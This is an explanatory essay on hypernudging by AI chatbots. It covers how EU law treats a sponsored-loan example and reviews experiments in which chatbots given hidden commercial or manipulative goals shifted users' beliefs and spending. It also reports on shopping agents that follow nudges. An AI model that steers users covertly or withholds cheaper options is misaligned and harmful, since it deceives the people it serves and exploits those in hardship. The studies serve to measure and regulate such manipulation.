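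The difference matters for detecting manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues propose training classifiers to detect manipulative text. Klenk doubts that text alone is enough, because a sentence such as "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or an ordinary complaint. A classifier given only the loan recommendation would have no information about the lender's payment or the credit union.

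Sunstein defends personalized guidance on the grounds that people often choose badly without it. He argues that "choice engines," AI tools that help consumers choose, could save people money and time by supplying missing information and correcting for biases, such as a car buyer's neglect of future fuel costs. Because people care about different things, he wants these tools to leave them free to choose. A good choice engine would have found the credit union and saved the borrower €115. It might even have used its memory of her unpaid rent to warn her against borrowing more, so the problem with the sponsored loan is not the memory itself. Sunstein accepts that self-interested companies could use the same tools to exploit consumers. His defense works best when the tool's owner earns nothing from the user's choice, but users will often struggle to tell whether that is the case.

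### The loan under existing EU law

Legal scholars have had to define hypernudging before asking whether it is lawful. Morozovaite, who studies hypernudging by large platforms, proposed nine criteria, all of which a case must meet. Jakubek (2026) reports in a master's thesis, *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, that five come from Thaler and Sunstein's idea of a nudge. The other four are that the influence is personalized, dynamic, predictive and delivered through a digital interface. Under this definition, even influence that adapts closely to the user is a hypernudge only if it is also a nudge.

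Jakubek also describes a classification by the legal scholars Mark Leiser and Cristiana Santos, who call hypernudging the "darkest pattern" because users are least able to perceive it. Some of these systems follow a clear but hidden logic that an auditor can reconstruct. Others can produce different outputs from the same input, and even the choice architect cannot predict them. Most chatbots are of the second kind, so an investigator who retypes the borrower's question may get a different answer. A regulator would probably need the company's records or many repeated trials.

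The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has prohibited certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Hiding the lender's payment is probably deceptive. If the company disclosed the payment, a regulator would have to show manipulation. Mooij and Puri quote European Commission guidelines that describe manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors." Unpaid rent looks like such a factor. It could still be difficult to show that the chatbot was "purposefully" manipulative if it had learned that mentioning jobs works from sales figures rather than from anyone's instructions.

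The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behavior by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. This element looks satisfied, because a user who has not heard of the cheaper loan cannot easily make an informed decision. It is harder to show that the technique caused her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, since people with a broken car and no savings often borrow anyway. Even if the company's tests proved that the recommendation raised borrowing among such users from 5 to 8 percent, they would not prove that she would not have borrowed without it.

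Finally, the practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An extra €115 in interest hardly seems significant, even for someone in arrears. If she is likely to miss payments, borrow again to cover them and lose her home, the threshold is much easier to reach, and a regulator need not wait for that to happen. Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a group. A million borrowers who each lost €115 would lose €115 million together, but it is unclear from the wording whether small losses can be added up.

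Article 5(1)(b) seems closer to the case. It prohibits exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation with the aim or effect of distorting behavior. Because it requires no manipulative or deceptive technique, a "sponsored" label would not be a complete defense. But the Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty as an example, and someone a month behind on her rent may be far less poor. The threshold of significant harm also applies here, but without any mention of groups. The provision fits Mooij and Puri's own example less well. In that example, a user in distress over a breakup asks for advice, and the chatbot suggests self-care and links to shops selling clothes and shoes. The user's distress does not come from age, disability or an economic situation, and buying a pair of shoes rarely causes significant harm.

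In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act that dealt mainly with high-risk systems and would have left both prohibitions unchanged. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation if it complies with the law, so the Act's treatment of advertising depends largely on what other laws require.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, whether or not they cause significant harm. It covers only online platforms, which store information for users and disseminate it to the public, and a private chat does not obviously do that. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it uncertain whether the Act covers AI agents. Even if the Act does cover them, Article 25 excludes practices covered by data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against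 misleading and aggressive selling. The loan would probably fall under the directive, and so outside Article 25.

The directive does not require significant harm either. A practice need only be likely to lead the average consumer to a purchase or similar decision they would not otherwise have made. Concealing the lender's payment would probably be misleading. If the company disclosed the payment, a regulator could argue that the recommendation was aggressive. One relevant factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The chatbot's memory could be evidence against the company, although a court would have to decide whether a company "knows" what is in a chat history that no employee has read.

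The "average consumer" standard is harder to apply. EU courts define this consumer as reasonably informed and circumspect, and Mooij and Puri ask whether such a person should assume that every chatbot conversation has a commercial purpose, even one about a recipe for apple pie. When they wrote, OpenAI had reportedly paused its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, but they expected financial pressure to revive the idea.

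They consider protecting prompts instead of people, so that a company could advertise beside the prompt about apple pie but not beside the one about a breakup. They object that software would then determine who is vulnerable, with whatever biases its developers had built in. They also consider limiting advertisers to, say, ten pieces of personal data. This rule would be clear but hard to enforce, and even a little data can undermine someone's autonomy, as a single piece would in the loan case.

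Jakubek concludes that the law on online choice architecture is fragmented and uncertain. She blames legislators for making small changes to consumer laws that were not written for digital influence, and the EU's Court of Justice for important but ambiguous shifts in interpretation. The uncertainty hurts companies as well as consumers, because a company that cannot avoid steering people needs to know how much the law allows.

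### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) acknowledges that the old framework predates personalization and the attention economy. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements across the EU.

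The proposal's ban on deceptive and manipulative design would close the gap left by the Digital Services Act, because it covers any trader with an online interface. The directive's description of vulnerable consumers refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal would add any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She points out that money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The borrower would have to show that her arrears were grave enough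 to impair her judgment, which could be hard because many people who are short of money think clearly about it.

The Commission's impact assessment favored a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which would have suited the loan case better than anything now in force. The proposal omits that ban, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. Article 12 prohibits advertising based on profiling only if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or if the advertising uses sensitive categories of data, which include health but not debt. Article 12 might apply if the borrower had told the chatbot that she fell behind because of an illness, and it used that to choose the advertisement.

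Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, accuses the Commission of treating personalized advertising and addictive design too leniently. By contrast, the technology industry trade association CCIA complains in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that the act duplicates existing EU rules.

The rules on addictive design matter most for companion apps. Article 17 recognizes that some AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but according to Domínguez de Olazábal it mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In its consultation, 58 percent of those who supported EU action preferred that users opt in. An off switch has the weakness Yeung found in privacy notices, because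 it protects only people who find and use it, and companion app users would have to do so while talking to something designed to prolong the conversation.

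## What experiments show about the power of personalized influence

Yeung calls hypernudges "extraordinarily powerful," and her case relies on that claim. She used it to answer the objection that shops have always arranged their goods to sell more. Experiments can test three versions of the claim separately: that a system influences people at all, that tailoring it to the person makes it more influential, and that continuing to adapt it strengthens the effect further. There is now good evidence that chatbots can influence people. The evidence on tailoring messages to the person is mixed, and published research has hardly examined adaptation that continues for months.

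### Ordinary nudges

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If that were right, the average person who was nudged would score higher than about two-thirds of those who were not. But studies that find no effect often go unpublished, which inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš et al., 2022) corrected for this by combining several models of how the missing studies might have distorted the results. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when the analysis used only the most precise result from each study.

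The title of their reply is stronger than their analysis supports. The data supported a small average effect and no average effect almost equally, and results varied so much that some nudges may work well. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as a new default, had an estimated effect of 0.12 or 0.23, while giving people information had an estimated effect of zero. Ranking a feed is closer to changing the structure of a choice. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* adds that the corrected figure would also be wrong if it assumed the wrong amount of publication bias.

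DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of this problem by obtaining the records of two American nudge units, which test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, these ordinary nudges had a small average effect, raising take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

Research on why nudges work also complicates Yeung's critique. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people are no more susceptible to nudges when they decide automatically than when they deliberate, but their susceptibility does depend on whether they already wanted the option being promoted. If so, a choice architect would gain more from knowing people's preferences than from knowing their biases, and large amounts of personal data are well suited to revealing those preferences.

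### Chatbots with hidden incentives

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, gave a chatbot goals that its users did not know about and measured how far it shifted the beliefs of 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant picked an everyday question about a subject such as money, health or relationships. Before discussing it with GPT-4o, they filled in a questionnaire on their background, values and personality, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed a related statement, for example that AI can provide emotional support. They rated the statement again after 5 to 10 exchanges.

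The experiment had six conditions. The chatbot had a harmful incentive, a prosocial incentive or no incentive, each with or without the participant's profile. A harmful incentive might be to steer people toward sponsored products, and the matching prosocial incentive might be to point out cheaper ones.

In the paper's first version, harmful incentives moved beliefs an average of 10.38 points in the intended direction when the chatbot had a profile and 9.70 points when it did not. When the incentives were prosocial, beliefs moved away from the intended direction, by an average of 0.36 points with a profile and 2.77 points without one. Participants whose chatbot had no hidden incentive moved 1.44 points on average.

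The minus signs are puzzling because Shen and colleagues report an average of 5.83 points across all four conditions with a hidden incentive, and four groups of similar size would average about 5.8 only if the prosocial shifts counted as positive. Participants may therefore have moved slightly toward the prosocial goal rather than away from it. Either way, the shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

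Shen and colleagues suggest that prosocial advice moved people less because it pushed them toward views they already held, which left less room for movement. Harmful goals may therefore not be more persuasive in themselves. Half of the participants who faced a hidden incentive moved 2 points or less, so much of the average effect came from a minority who moved a long way.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured behavior as well as belief. Their experiments at Google DeepMind had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a public policy, a fictitious investment or a fictitious health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave one version of the chatbot a covert goal, such as winning support for police facial recognition, and told it not to deceive anyone. They told another version to use manipulative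 tactics. A control group read cards that also argued for one side, so the experiments measured the chatbot's effect beyond that of slanted reading material.

The table shows the share of participants who changed sides, counting only those who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards. It also shows the share of all participants who then committed some of their bonus payment.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
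|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot was most effective in finance, where it roughly tripled the odds of changing sides. Its effect on behavior was smaller. Participants in the finance experiments put their bonus into the mix of funds they had chosen, so the higher figure partly reflects confidence in their own decision. In public policy, the difference in donations could be due to chance, but the share willing to sign a petition rose from 34 percent with the cards to about 40 percent with either chatbot.

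In health, the chatbot with a covert goal did no better than the cards at changing people's minds, and it did worse at strengthening the preferences they already had. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training made it cautious and repetitive. The health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were also more persuasive than the cards in the other domains. Results differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, but those comparisons include people who only read cards, so they do not show that AI influences one population more than another.

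### Manipulative wording is a poor guide to influence

In the policy experiments, 30.3 percent of the chatbot's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 percent when it was not. Yet the two versions changed about the same number of minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, perhaps because people noticed and resented them.

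Shen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They scored every conversation on nine measures from earlier research, including truthfulness and manipulative language, and compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Eight of the nine had no significant relationship with the size of the shift. The exception, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which explains only about 2 percent of the variation in how participants ranked by belief change.

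This makes sense if influence depends on the listener and on what the chatbot leaves out. In the earlier example of the sponsored loan, omitting the credit union could determine which loan the user chose without a single manipulative sentence. Poor measurement may also be partly responsible. The automated judge that Akbulut and colleagues used agreed with human labels only 57 percent of the time on a set of difficult cases, and such errors would hide a real relationship. For now, the classifiers that El-Sayed and colleagues proposed might catch objectionable methods, but a regulator would learn little from them about who had been affected.

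### How much does a profile add?

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, giving the chatbot the participant's profile increased the effect of harmful steering by 0.68 points, from 9.70 to 10.38. The chatbot did use the profiles. Human raters gave conversations an average of 3.83 out of 5 for personalization when the chatbot had a profile and 2.00 when it did not, although they rated only 17 conversations. But with about 170 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.68-point difference runs from roughly −4 to +5 points, so the profile could have made harmful steering about 50 percent stronger or weakened it.

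Profiles did little to improve predictions either. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the participant's final rating. GPT-4o's predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.460 without the profile and 0.453 with it, and only one of the other three models improved noticeably. If a person's age, values and personality barely help a model predict their response, that information may not help it influence them.

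Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seem to show the opposite. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 percent compared with a human opponent who lacked them. Without them, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage over a human. The 81 percent figure doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because it compares a machine with a person. GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had the personal facts, but that is weak evidence that the facts made it more persuasive.

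Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, compared chatbots with other chatbots, testing 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Personalization added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the amount of factual material in the answers mattered most. This study gives the better estimate of what a profile adds to political persuasion, because its sample was very large and its comparison was direct. Advertising may be different. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones, in consumer marketing as well as politics.

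None of these studies compares personalization with no personalization at all, because a chatbot without a profile still responds to what the user types. If someone mentions unpaid rent, the chatbot can tailor its replies to that without a questionnaire. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was about 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a short written message, perhaps partly because the chatbot could answer each person's doubts. But a conversation also contains more material and holds attention for longer, so that figure does not isolate the effect of adapting to each person.

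### One-time tailoring and continuous adaptation

Giving a chatbot a person's profile before a conversation tailors its influence only once, whereas Yeung's hypernudge keeps learning from what the person does. An early experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to the hypernudge. People chose repeatedly between two options that had the same number of wins to give out over the game. An algorithm tried to steer them toward one option, the target, by deciding when to place the wins in response to their choices. It had been trained on a neural network that imitated human players. It could, for example, use up the other option's wins on rounds when the player was likely to pick the target anyway. People picked the target about 70 percent of the time.

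The experiment shows that a system can steer people by adapting to their previous choices, even if it knows nothing else about them. But the players had no reason to prefer either option beforehand, and little was at stake. A fixed schedule of wins designed for the same purpose might also have steered them, so we can't tell from the 70 percent how much the adapting contributed.

Shen and colleagues' sessions took about 20 minutes, whereas a commercial system could adapt to a person for far longer. Their chatbot could not try a different approach the following week with someone it had failed to persuade. It had no record of the person's purchases or late-night scrolling, and nobody was adjusting it to raise revenue. A platform that learned from millions of failed attempts might be considerably more persuasive.

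Laboratory results could also overstate the power of real systems. Researchers pay participants to stay in the conversation and usually measure beliefs as soon as it ends. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants a month later, roughly 40 percent of the original effect remained. Outside a study, people also talk to friends, see competing advertisements and close the app. Small effects could build up over months, or stop growing once the system had reached everyone it could persuade, as with repeated prompts.

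Measuring the effect of continuous adaptation would require at least three groups over several months. The first would use an assistant that treated everyone alike, the second an assistant fitted to each person once at the start, and the third an assistant that kept updating. The difference between the second and third groups would be the effect that Yeung's argument depends on. If beliefs varied as much as they did in Shen and colleagues' study, each group would need about 7,600 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference. Few universities could run such an experiment for months, and a large platform that could do it easily might never publish the result.

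### Would an AI agent resist the nudges?

People might hope to escape this influence by leaving their choices to an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as shopping on their behalf. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested 14 models on a game earlier researchers had given to people. The player sees a table of baskets containing hidden prizes, spends points to reveal individual prizes, and then chooses a basket. The nudges were ordinary, such as a default basket or a suggestion.

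People chose a particular basket 88 percent of the time when it was the default and 51 percent of the time when it was not. GPT-4o and three other models chose the default every time. This did not hurt their results, because the default was usually a good basket. Nearly all the models earned at least as much as people did.

Random suggestions were a better test of judgment, since following them didn't generally help. When a suggestion came after a provisional choice, people followed it 25 percent of the time, while many models followed it 42 to 77 percent. Most models also earned less than people in these rounds.

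The strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were about as sensitive as people, who often accepted the default. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took the default 99 percent of the time, but even a low level of reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much. A company offering a cheap shopping agent would therefore have a reason to limit reasoning.

The game is artificial, but Cherep and colleagues cite an earlier study, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), as evidence that nudges can also have large effects on agents in realistic web environments. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that several families of models that operate graphical interfaces were susceptible to nudges, and notes that the user who delegated the task bears the consequences. A seller may not even need data about that user. If thousands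 of customers rely on the same model, the seller could test page layouts on a copy of it until one works, then show that layout to every agent that visits.
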